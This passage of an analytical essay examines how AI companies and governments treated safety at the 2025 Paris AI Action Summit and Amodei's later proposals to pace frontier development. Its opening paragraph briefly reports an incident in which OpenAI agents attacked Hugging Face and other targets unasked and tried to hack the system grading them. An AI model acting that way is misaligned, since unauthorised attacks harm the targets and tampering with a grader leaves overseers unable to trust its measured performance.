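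Eight months later, he had changed his mind about slowing down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei (2026) wrote that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The other was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

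He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
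- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei insisted that "pacing" meant companies taking enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had, rather than halting training. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one. Models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a serious way, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Newer models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so extra time is now more useful.

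This essay and the Paris statement both discuss outside evaluation, but in Paris Amodei had only asked governments to arrange it, while in September 2026 Anthropic made a promise of its own. Amodei had also gone further than in June. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* points out that he had argued then for giving governments the power to intervene when a dangerous system was about to be deployed. Now he wanted to manage the speed of the whole industry.

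Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports that President Trump refused, telling people that "whoever wins AI wins".

In the November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, with compulsory testing, government power to block dangerous models, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that even if the company kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he had moved only from keeping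 up with the technology to slowing it somewhat.

### Was Anthropic racing while asking others for restraint?

In his statement on the Paris summit, Amodei asked for transparency and measurement, not restraint, and the rules would have applied to Anthropic as well. The obvious complaint, that Anthropic was itself building the technology it warned about, is therefore rather weak. Anthropic would have found the rules easier to follow than some competitors because it had already published a framework, but this is no reason for the others not to publish theirs.

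The complaint is stronger against the later essays. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". By then, in Karpf's view, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had already filed a confidential draft of the listing document, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company.

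Karpf's best point is that the evaluators are unlikely to act as an independent check on Anthropic. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but those supervisors have the force of the state behind them. An evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as an independent check on Enron. Amodei did call on governments, in the September essay, to require other frontier developers to admit evaluators too, and in November he proposed making this a legal requirement for all of them. A law would give the evaluators the backing Karpf thinks they need, but it would not by itself close the pay gap.

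Amodei's general reply is that if a careful company succeeds, others will copy its practices to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices swayed them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

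Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

Other companies did follow Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, which gives Amodei some support. But most waited for the Seoul deadline, and Anthropic has since dropped its own commitment to pause. Government pressure seems to have influenced companies at least as much as Anthropic's example did. Amodei has himself given a reason to rely on that pressure. In January 2026, he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian states and wrote that there was "so much money to be made"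 that restraint would be very difficult.

### Does a democratic lead make agreement harder?

Another objection, to Anthropic's first demand in Paris, is that countries trying to beat each other are less likely to agree on limits. A government that loses access to chips may also see talk of safety as one more way to hold it back. The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the September essay this way. As quoted by Alberto, it accused Amodei of trying "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but doubts that Amodei's "aggressively adversarial framing" helps.

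Amodei's answer is that American companies can give up part of their lead over China to be more cautious, as long as China stays behind. In January 2026, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry in the critical period. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September he proposed combining slower development with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of models. He also wants to talk to China, and in November he welcomed the new channel between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

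Whether this works depends on how long it takes to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If a year or two is enough, the United States can use its lead to take that time, and an agreement with China would be useful but not essential. If Lifland is right, China has to agree to slow down, and Amodei's requests in Paris on chips make his requests on security harder to achieve.

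## What did the other AI companies say and do in Paris?

Most of the other companies liked the summit. OpenAI, Google and Mistral used it to promote faster adoption of AI, and Hugging Face welcomed the attention to open models. Microsoft was also favourable but asked for more research on severe risks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is the only other company leader known to have voiced worries close to Amodei's. He did so in an interview the same week that Google's chief executive told world leaders the biggest risk could be missing out.

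### OpenAI

OpenAI published its expectations for the summit on 7 February, in the website post that also reported on its safety promises. It most looked forward to discussing how AI could "drive economic growth", and it brought its own series of events on AI economics to Paris. It welcomed the summit's "wider focus on opportunities and innovation" and was confident that Paris would be "another important milestone" towards responsible AI.

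Much of the post was about customers. The drug company Sanofi was using OpenAI's models to speed up clinical trials, and the telecoms group Orange planned to adapt OpenAI's speech model to regional African languages. OpenAI had opened its first office in continental Europe in Paris the year before, and it went to the Business Day at Station F partly to find more French customers. The company described its safety framework at some length but did not ask governments to do anything about severe risks. This is the clearest difference from Anthropic's statement, which consisted mostly of requests to governments.

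Sam Altman was more outspoken about regulation. At a panel in Berlin on 7 February, someone asked him about the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Courthouse News' *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* (2025) reports that he promised to comply and to "respect the wishes of the European people", but warned of economic effects that would lead to social ones. He wanted to release products in Europe as quickly as in the rest of the world.

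The next day Altman published an op-ed in the French newspaper Le Monde. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations* reports that he placed AI at the centre of an "existential challenge" for the EU. He was referring to Europe's future if it failed to make room for AI, whereas "existential" in AI safety debates normally refers to the survival of humanity. Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* quotes his remedy: "we must allow innovators to innovate, builders to build and developers to develop."

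On 11 February the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Fox News (2025) reports that Altman applauded the speech. The applause alone is weak evidence that he agreed, because a chief executive has good reasons to be polite to his own country's vice-president, but it fits what Altman had written three days earlier.

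Altman also compared Paris with the two earlier summits in an interview quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, saying, "It seems like very different energy." He said people were excited, and he thought they were now telling themselves that "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe". He therefore saw the new mood as good for safety, though he didn't explain how excitement would lead to safer models.

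### Google's two messages

Sundar Pichai gave the most optimistic speech by a company leader on 10 February. In *The AI Action Summit*, Pichai (2025) said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." He argued that every generation worries about what new technology will do to its children and is almost always wrong. His family in Chennai had waited five years for a telephone, which spared them four-hour round trips to ask for his mother's blood test results. He said AI was now spreading much faster because the price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) had fallen from four dollars to 13 cents in 18 months.

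Telephones are good evidence that people overestimate the harm from ordinary technologies. They are much weaker evidence about the systems discussed at Bletchley, which might help someone make a biological weapon or act against their developers' wishes. Pichai didn't discuss those dangers, even though Google DeepMind had issued a new version of its framework for severe risks only days before. The problems he listed were inaccurate answers, misuse such as deepfakes, the effects on work, the demand for energy and the digital divide.

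Pichai had four pieces of advice for policymakers:

- address the risks without holding back innovation
- rely on existing laws and fill the gaps, instead of writing entirely new ones
- align the rules across countries
- invest in infrastructure, training and adoption, including by governments themselves

Hassabis, by contrast, told Axios at the summit that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it turns into a race (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). He said rules would work only if they were international, and he saw few signs of that. "There seems to be less cooperation," he said, comparing AI with climate change. "That doesn't bode well." He was also surprised that economists and philosophers spent so little time on what the world should look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), "given the relatively short timelines".

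By this he meant about five years, the figure that Transformer cited in its attack on the summit. But he also said in Paris that AI was overhyped in the near term. He later explained, according to ITPro, that AI would not be a "silver bullet" for everything within a couple of years and that AGI was "still quite a few years away".

Pichai runs a company that sells cloud computing and consumer products, and he was addressing governments that buy and regulate them. Hassabis runs the laboratory that is trying to build AGI. They were also talking about different periods, since most of Pichai's examples, such as translation, flood forecasts and driverless taxis, already existed. A person can consistently think that today's AI should spread faster and that the AI of 2030 could be dangerous.

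Pichai and Hassabis both asked for rules that match across borders, Pichai because AI "can't flourish" under a patchwork of regulations and Hassabis because countries would otherwise compete with each other. Business Today's *Sundar Pichai At Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports that Pichai conceded AI could be used for good or ill and called his approach "bold and responsible".

This explains why Google could hold both views but not why it presented them so unequally. In his speech, Pichai asked the audience to applaud Hassabis, who was in the room, for his Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins, but didn't mention Hassabis's worries. Governments heard Google's optimistic view from the stage, but its concerns appeared in a news interview three days after the summit ended.

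### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, spoke on stage shortly after Pichai and made much the same argument. "We need Europeans, and we need the world, to actually adopt the technology faster," he told Axios' interviewer. Mistral stood to gain from faster adoption because it was the developer best placed to win European customers who preferred a European supplier.

Mistral also used the summit to enter a new market. On 10 February Helsing (2025), a European defence company whose strike drones Ukraine was already using, announced a partnership with Mistral to develop AI for the battlefield. They planned to work on "vision-language-action" models, which turn images and ordinary-language instructions into a machine's actions. An operator might, for example, tell a drone what to look for instead of steering it. Mensch said the partnership would help secure "Europe's strategic advantage".

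The governments' Paris Statement applied only to civil uses of AI, so it did not cover the defense partnership between Mistral and Helsing. In their announcement, the two companies promised "faster, more reliable decisions" and better cooperation between people and machines, but did not say which decisions a person would always have to make. Mistral was still advertising the partnership in April 2026, in *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026).

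Mensch is not known to have discussed catastrophic risks in Paris or to have explained why Mistral had not published a safety framework, even though the deadline for doing so expired as he took the stage.

### Hugging Face, Mozilla and the case for open models

Hugging Face, the only company to sign the Paris Statement, doesn't seem to have explained its decision publicly, but the text suited a company that depends on open models. In the English version released by the Élysée, the signatories named "solutions – focusing on open AI models" as one of their three main principles and promised to avoid market concentration. Hugging Face signed even though its own government had refused to. In a submission to the American government, Hugging Face (2025) described itself as a "community-driven U.S. company".

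With Salesforce and the Canadian developer Cohere, Hugging Face also presented a system that rates the energy use of AI models from one to five stars, much like the labels on fridges. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* explains that the system tests open models automatically, whereas developers of closed models have to submit them for evaluation in a protected environment. This difference is an argument for openness, because outsiders need the developer's cooperation to measure a closed model but not an open one.

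Mozilla made the same case more broadly. Its chair, Mitchell Baker, wrote in *Paris AI Action Summit* that the Paris summit had moved on from the view at Bletchley that open-source AI was a risk, and that openness was "essential" to AI safety. She was pleased that Ursula von der Leyen and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had supported open-source AI, Modi partly because it could increase trust and reduce bias.

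Baker was judging an event she had helped to prepare as a member of its steering committee. She also counted the €109 billion of investment as good news for "Public AI", by which she meant infrastructure that goes beyond "private, purely profit-driven AI", although nearly all of that money was for private data centres.

Hassabis gave the main argument against Baker's view in his interview. He said that Google supported open science and that openness "makes progress go faster", but that nobody had worked out how to stop "bad actors" from using general-purpose technology for harm. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Baker's argument is strong for most of the models on Hugging Face, which are too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker for a model that has crossed one of the danger thresholds from the Seoul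 commitments, and she didn't say how she would treat such a model.

### Microsoft, Meta and the companies that kept quiet

Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's delegation, gave her view of the summit a week later in Microsoft's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*. She approved of the summit's breadth and attendance. Her first priority for what came next was the International AI Safety Report, which she said should "compel" companies and governments to invest in better evidence and better protection against the risks of advanced AI. She wanted the scientists behind the report, the government safety institutes and the companies with safety frameworks to learn from each other's work much faster.

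She also supported ROOST and the G7's voluntary reporting framework, which Microsoft had signed up for. Microsoft was setting up a foundation for responsible AI with the Emirati company G42 and an Abu Dhabi university. The foundation would focus on the Middle East and poorer countries.

Crampton took the science of severe risk more seriously than anyone else who praised the summit, but she didn't criticise the organisers for giving it so little attention. She proposed only research, reporting and shared tools, none of which would have stopped Microsoft from releasing a model.

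Meta's best-documented contribution was to the cultural programme. Its *Partnering With Artists for the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) describes two installations it commissioned from artists working with open-source AI, one of which it presented with the French national library. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the summit that "governments should support open source AI", according to heise online's *Yann LeCun does not believe in the future of generative AI*. A few days later, at a security conference in Germany, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued for open-source AI as a way for Europe and the United States to work together and stay ahead, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan at the Munich Security Conference* (2025).

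xAI is not known to have commented publicly on the summit, and neither are DeepSeek, Zhipu or the other Chinese developers. The Chinese government signed the Paris Statement, but that doesn't show what the Chinese companies thought of it.

### The positions compared

The table lists what each company did and said around the summit. "None known" means we know of no public statement from Paris, though the company may well have expressed a view elsewhere.

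| Company | View of the summit | View of regulation | Statement on severe risk | New promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A missed opportunity | Governments should enforce transparency about safety plans | Weapons, and AI that acts on its own in harmful ways | None |
| OpenAI | "Another important milestone" | Will obey EU law, but expects it to have economic costs | Described its own framework; no request to governments | A revised framework later in 2025 |
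| Google | Pichai enthusiastic; Hassabis worried about the lack of cooperation | Existing laws first, with rules aligned across countries | None from Pichai; Hassabis on the race and on misuse | None on severe risk |
| Mistral | Favourable | None known | None known | None on severe risk; a defence partnership |
| Hugging Face | Signed the Paris Statement | None known | None known | None on severe risk; energy ratings |
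| Microsoft | Favourable, with a list of next steps | Common voluntary reporting across borders | More research, building on the International AI Safety Report | None on its own models; a foundation for responsible AI |
| Meta | Took part; no overall verdict known | Governments should support open-source AI | None known | None |
| xAI and Chinese developers | None known | None known | None known | None known |

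OpenAI's promise of a revised framework is the only entry in the last column about a company's own frontier models, and it let OpenAI decide what the revision would contain.

### Does commercial position explain the differences?

Each company's commercial position explains quite well what it talked about. Hugging Face and Meta, which gave away models or helped others to do so, asked for support for open models. Mistral wanted customers and computing power. It was planning a data centre in Essonne, and faster adoption of AI would help to use its capacity.

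Microsoft also needed French sites and electricity. Computer Weekly reports that the company was building a data centre near Mulhouse, expanding in Paris and Marseille, and planning to have 25,000 GPUs available by the end of 2025. This gave Microsoft a reason to stay on good terms with the hosts. That explanation fits OpenAI and Google less well, since neither was among the 14 investors in Macron's package.

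European customers probably mattered more to those two. OpenAI had just announced that some European customers could keep their data within the EU, and Altman complained about having to release products later in Europe. Regulators had published guidance that week on which uses of AI the EU would ban, so companies had a good reason to lobby at the time. None of them gave figures for how much of its revenue was at stake.

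Nationality explains very little. The American companies ranged from Anthropic, which criticised the summit, to Hugging Face, which signed its final text.

Commercial interests don't fully explain the companies' reactions to the summit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, keep their best models closed, sell to European businesses and need enormous amounts of computing power, yet their published verdicts were almost opposite. Anthropic did have a commercial reason to speak up, because it sells itself as the careful developer, but OpenAI could have taken the same position and had a safety framework to support it. The remaining difference seems to come from what the leaders believed, or at least from what they thought worth saying to governments.

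### Short forecasts and a cheerful summit

The leaders of three developers in Paris expected very powerful AI fairly soon, and two of those developers, OpenAI and Google, praised a summit that hardly discussed it. Altman had told an audience in Berlin to be "very skeptical" of claims that progress was about to run out, and said that within a couple of years AI would do things many people had thought computers never would. Pichai gave no date for AGI but called AI the most profound shift of our lifetimes. LeCun, by contrast, doubted that the current kind of AI had much of a future, so he had little reason to want an urgent meeting about it.

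At an event that Crampton also attended, Yoshua Bengio said that companies were too focused on competing to invest enough in research on risks, according to a summary by Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank. He thought they lacked incentives to change, such as liability for harm. Hassabis, whose own company was competing, said something similar about the effect of competition on safety. Competition accounts for OpenAI's and Google's behaviour, but Anthropic was under the same pressure and still complained.

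The programme gave companies little encouragement to discuss safety. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* notes that it included no follow-up from the companies on their Seoul promises. That is a reasonable excuse for the safety teams but a poor one for the chief executives, because Pichai chose what went into his speech and Altman chose to write about innovators in Le Monde.

In interviews with Le Monde and the radio station France Inter at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Mensch suggested that the warnings were insincere, calling the alarming predictions of Altman and Amodei mostly a distraction. If companies warned of catastrophe to distract governments from other problems, Paris would have been an ideal place to do it, with dozens of governments present and a new European law coming into force, but OpenAI and Google mostly talked about growth there.

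A more ordinary explanation fits the evidence better, which is that describing a possible catastrophe would have made it harder to argue for lighter rules. Arab News reports that many participants were pressing the EU to soften its regulations. Altman and Pichai may have sincerely believed that the benefits would come first and the dangers could wait, but that belief also suited what they wanted from European governments.

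### Whether the division lasted

OpenAI's tone changed within a year. In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). That June, he spoke to G7 leaders in the French Alps with Amodei and Hassabis. According to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), he expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two. He told the leaders that citizens, not companies, should make the rules, and that technologists "don't have any special wisdom about humanity".

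He may not have reversed his position, since in 2025 he objected to European rules that delayed products, and in 2026 he asked for rules on much more powerful systems. But he already expected rapid progress when he came to Paris, and he could have raised both points then.

By the time of the G7 meeting, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis disagreed more about what to do than about the danger. TechRound reports that Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to set standards and isolate rivals such as China, while Altman argued for broad access to AI and warned against concentrating power. Hassabis proposed an international body for technical standards, which would update them every quarter. He now expected AI to surpass people in most fields in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, so his forecast had barely changed since Paris.

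Google still sent two messages. Pichai (2026) had addressed other world leaders in New Delhi four months before Hassabis made his proposal. In that speech, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, he recalled travelling by train as a student through the coastal city of Visakhapatnam, where Google was now building an AI hub as part of a $15 billion investment in India.

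## How did safety lose its place on the summit's agenda?

France had largely settled the summit's agenda in 2024, before company leaders came to Paris in February 2025. It had chosen the summit's new name by May 2024 and its priorities by July, before Donald Trump won the American election and before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the model that shocked Silicon Valley. Those events came too late to have removed severe risks from the agenda, but they made it harder to put those risks back. The American government objected to the Paris Statement, though mostly to passages that stayed in it.

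### France chooses a new direction

Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for Macron, had led a government-appointed AI commission that reported in early 2024. According to Pouget, the commission largely dismissed the dangers of frontier models as hype. It suggested that governments were using these dangers to justify rules that would keep out new competitors and so help the American companies that already dominated AI. It also attacked an American order that made cloud companies tell the US government when foreign customers trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination.

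Macron had political reasons to agree. He has promoted open AI since at least 2018 and wants Europe to follow a "third way", independent of the United States and China. France signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but it also nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken the restrictions on powerful models. Pouget thinks France designed its policy at least partly to oppose the American and British habit of treating AI as a security problem.

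Governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 already referred to "the AI Action Summit in France" in their final text. The South Korean hosts had dropped "safety" from their summit's title and added innovation and inclusion as main subjects, so France was continuing a change already under way. Axios headlined Bouverot's message that July *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

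The summit's themes also resemble the commission's report. Its members had wanted governments to worry less about existential risk (the possibility that AI could wipe out or permanently disempower humanity) and more about concentrated power, lost jobs and disappearing languages and cultures. Three of the summit's five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, and innovation and culture.

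Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity instead of risk management, CSIS reports, while Bouverot said she was broadening the conversation. "We need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks," she says in French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, and she wanted to do just as much to help AI turn out well. But she thought there was no evidence yet that AI could escape human control, and she called the period around Bletchley "a bit of a science fiction moment" that the world had moved past.

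Pouget warned in July 2024 that France could not simply deny the American and British view of AI's risks and needed its own proposals for dealing with them, partly because experts and the public were worried and the AI Act would cover misuse and loss of control anyway.

### The programme and the opening remarks

More than 30 countries, including France, supported the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and his colleagues. They concluded that AI could advance slowly or extremely fast, according to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. They also found evidence of emerging risks, such as AI that helps people carry out hacking or biological attacks, or that permanently evades human control. Methods for managing these risks were immature, but the researchers thought progress was possible.

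The organisers gave this work no prominent place at the summit. Wildeford complains that they pushed it into "one of many side events" and otherwise ignored it. Transformer contrasts the back room given to the work with the main stage, where company executives were speaking. None of these accounts names who made the decision.

Safety was still discussed in Paris at side events, where CSIS describes Bengio as "omnipresent". Some of these events were about loss of human control. But a head of government who followed the official programme could easily have heard little about severe risks.

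Bouverot opened the main forum on 10 February by criticising the "exaggerated fears" of people who focus on AI safety, according to the New York Times report *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025). The report calls the cheerful tone a deliberate decision by Macron and his lieutenants. In his RUSI article, Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a stronger message from the opening address, that delegates could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Bouverot may have said both. Her opening remarks repeated a position she had already made public, though, as Transformer's *Leaked* had quoted her using the phrase "science fiction" the week before the summit.

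### How governments drafted the Paris Statement

As part of the summit preparations, a working group on AI governance met for seven months. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its French and Indian chairs, Verdier and Singh, the group had members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The chairs wanted to map the whole field of AI governance, including safety frameworks.

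The EU had to approve the text of the Paris Statement formally. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) records that the European Commission showed drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted a final version on 4 February. All the member states had voted for it by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Only Italy added a statement, included in the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025), saying it wanted to decide later whether to join the new public-interest platform because there were "not enough details" about it.

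The Statement became less ambitious as the summit approached. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reports that the drafters reduced their aims on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. They also gave the United Nations a more prominent role and the OECD a smaller one. The Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) quotes an opening for the Statement in which governments promise to "close all digital divides", but in the final text they promise only to "bridge" them. The pledge probably quotes an earlier draft.

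Transformer published a leaked draft dated 30 January and later called the final text identical to it. The two differ only in the number of countries and a few footnotes. One sentence was different in the version of the Élysée text that circulated in Brussels on 7 February, where governments said they had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the final text, as in the leaked draft, they only took note of discussions elsewhere. Governments had therefore removed the reference to the working group's main project, perhaps because they could not agree on the mapping.

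The leaked draft drew harsh criticism. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, said the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes", with nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. Another expert, who remained anonymous, wanted governments to at least say they would prepare for companies building artificial general intelligence within a few years.

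The comparison with Bletchley supports these critics. The table compares the passages of the Bletchley Declaration that Transformer and Tech Policy Press quote with the English text of the Paris Statement that the Élysée released.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris Statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | AI poses "significant risks" and could cause "catastrophic" harm | No description of how severe the harm could be |
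| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No mention |
| Misuse | "Potential intentional misuse" | Risks to "information integrity" |
| What governments will do | Build "risk-based policies" | Continue work on transparency, and support a "global reflection" that includes safety |

The word "risks" appears only once in the Paris Statement, in the sentence about information integrity. The signatories used "safety" four times, including once in the name of the Bletchley summit. They said the benefits of AI depend on safety, which is true but doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. They named science as one of their three principles and looked forward to a planned UN scientific panel, but didn't mention the International AI Safety Report, which already existed.

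In Seoul, governments had hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit. That deadline was ignored, and the Statement doesn't set a new one.

One explanation is the number of countries involved. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique told Euronews that when so many countries draft a text together, the smallest common denominator is often "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". CSIS agrees that the size of the French summit made consensus much harder. This helps explain the vague language on jobs and the environment, but it is a less convincing explanation for the treatment of severe risks. The United States and China had both accepted the Bletchley wording, and nobody has shown that an earlier Paris draft contained similar passages that a country could have removed.

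### What can American pressure have changed?

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. If the report is right, the United States might seem responsible for the missing safety passages.

The final text suggests that the Americans didn't get their way on two of the three subjects, the UN and sustainability. The signatories cited UN resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, and the UN itself signed. They also put "Sustainable" in the title, made sustainability one of their six priorities and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. The third subject, existential risk, was missing from the final text, but it was also missing from the draft of 30 January.

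EU member states discussed a draft on 14 January, Trump took office on 20 January, and the leaked version followed on 30 January. American officials could have influenced the text between the two versions, which would fit the weaker language on the environment but not the greater prominence of the UN. The French government needed no persuading to leave out existential risk, since the summit's organiser had publicly rejected the idea.

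The approval process also made late demands hard to meet. The EU's 27 members had already voted by 10 February, and changing an important passage would have meant consulting them again. Small edits were still possible, though, as the change to the sentence about mapping shows.

American pressure probably mattered more as an obstacle to strengthening the text. Another government that tried to restore the Bletchley language in the last few days would have faced American opposition as well as French indifference, though there is no sign that any government tried.

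### JD Vance's speech

Vance gave his first address abroad as vice-president on 11 February. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, he said "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and added that "handwringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

The Times' article on the summit's second day, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, lists his four principles:

- American AI should remain the "gold standard" for the world.
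- Governments should avoid excessive regulation.
- AI should be free from ideological bias.
- Nobody should turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship.

Vance spent much of the speech on European law. He attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation", and the EU's privacy law for burdening small firms with compliance costs. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American-designed chips, and warned the other leaders against AI deals with authoritarian regimes, clearly meaning China.

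Vance's speech defended big technology companies but also criticised them. With Sundar Pichai in the audience, he mocked Google for an image generator that had produced a black George Washington. He said that when large companies ask for safety rules, politicians should check whether the rules would protect the public or just keep out competitors. Bouverot's commission had made nearly the same argument a year earlier, although France wanted to weaken the dominance of American companies, while Vance wanted America to stay ahead.

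Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen gave her speech, which was also mostly about growth. Macron, who spoke after Vance, favoured cutting red tape but argued that some regulation was necessary because people would reject AI they could not trust. The three leaders disagreed sharply about European law, but none of them made severe risks a priority.

The text of the Statement was finished by then, so the speech can't have weakened it. But the speech showed other governments what to expect from Washington. In the Financial Times' report *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute described it as "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration.

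### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The Times reports that American officials objected to the words "inclusive and sustainable". An official from a signatory country who attended the talks told the Financial Times that the problem was language about multilateralism, meaning cooperation through international bodies. CSIS mentions both objections. These explanations are plausible because the disputed wording was still in the text when the Americans refused to sign.

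The refusal was unsurprising. A week earlier, Transformer had questioned whether the Trump administration would accept a text about diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. On the opening day, Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported that sources expected the United States not to sign.

Britain's reasons for not signing are harder to assess. A government spokesman said Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", and denied a connection with the American refusal. A person close to the government gave the Financial Times a different reason, saying the wording was "too restrictive".

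The official complaint about security has some basis. The signatories didn't discuss terrorists, cyber attacks or weapons, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that week that Britain would go ahead with compulsory testing of AI models. But Britain could not reasonably object to the footnote limiting the Statement to civil uses, because earlier summits had the same limit. Rejecting a non-binding text for being vague is also odd when signing it would have had so few consequences. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

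Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, suggest that Britain made its decision because it wanted to stay close to Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. Before the summit, Bradley had argued that if the Americans stayed out, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". This explanation rests on circumstantial evidence, but it accounts for the timing better than the official reasons do. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, so it had not turned against international cooperation in general.

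Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime.

### Trump, DeepSeek and the wish for investment

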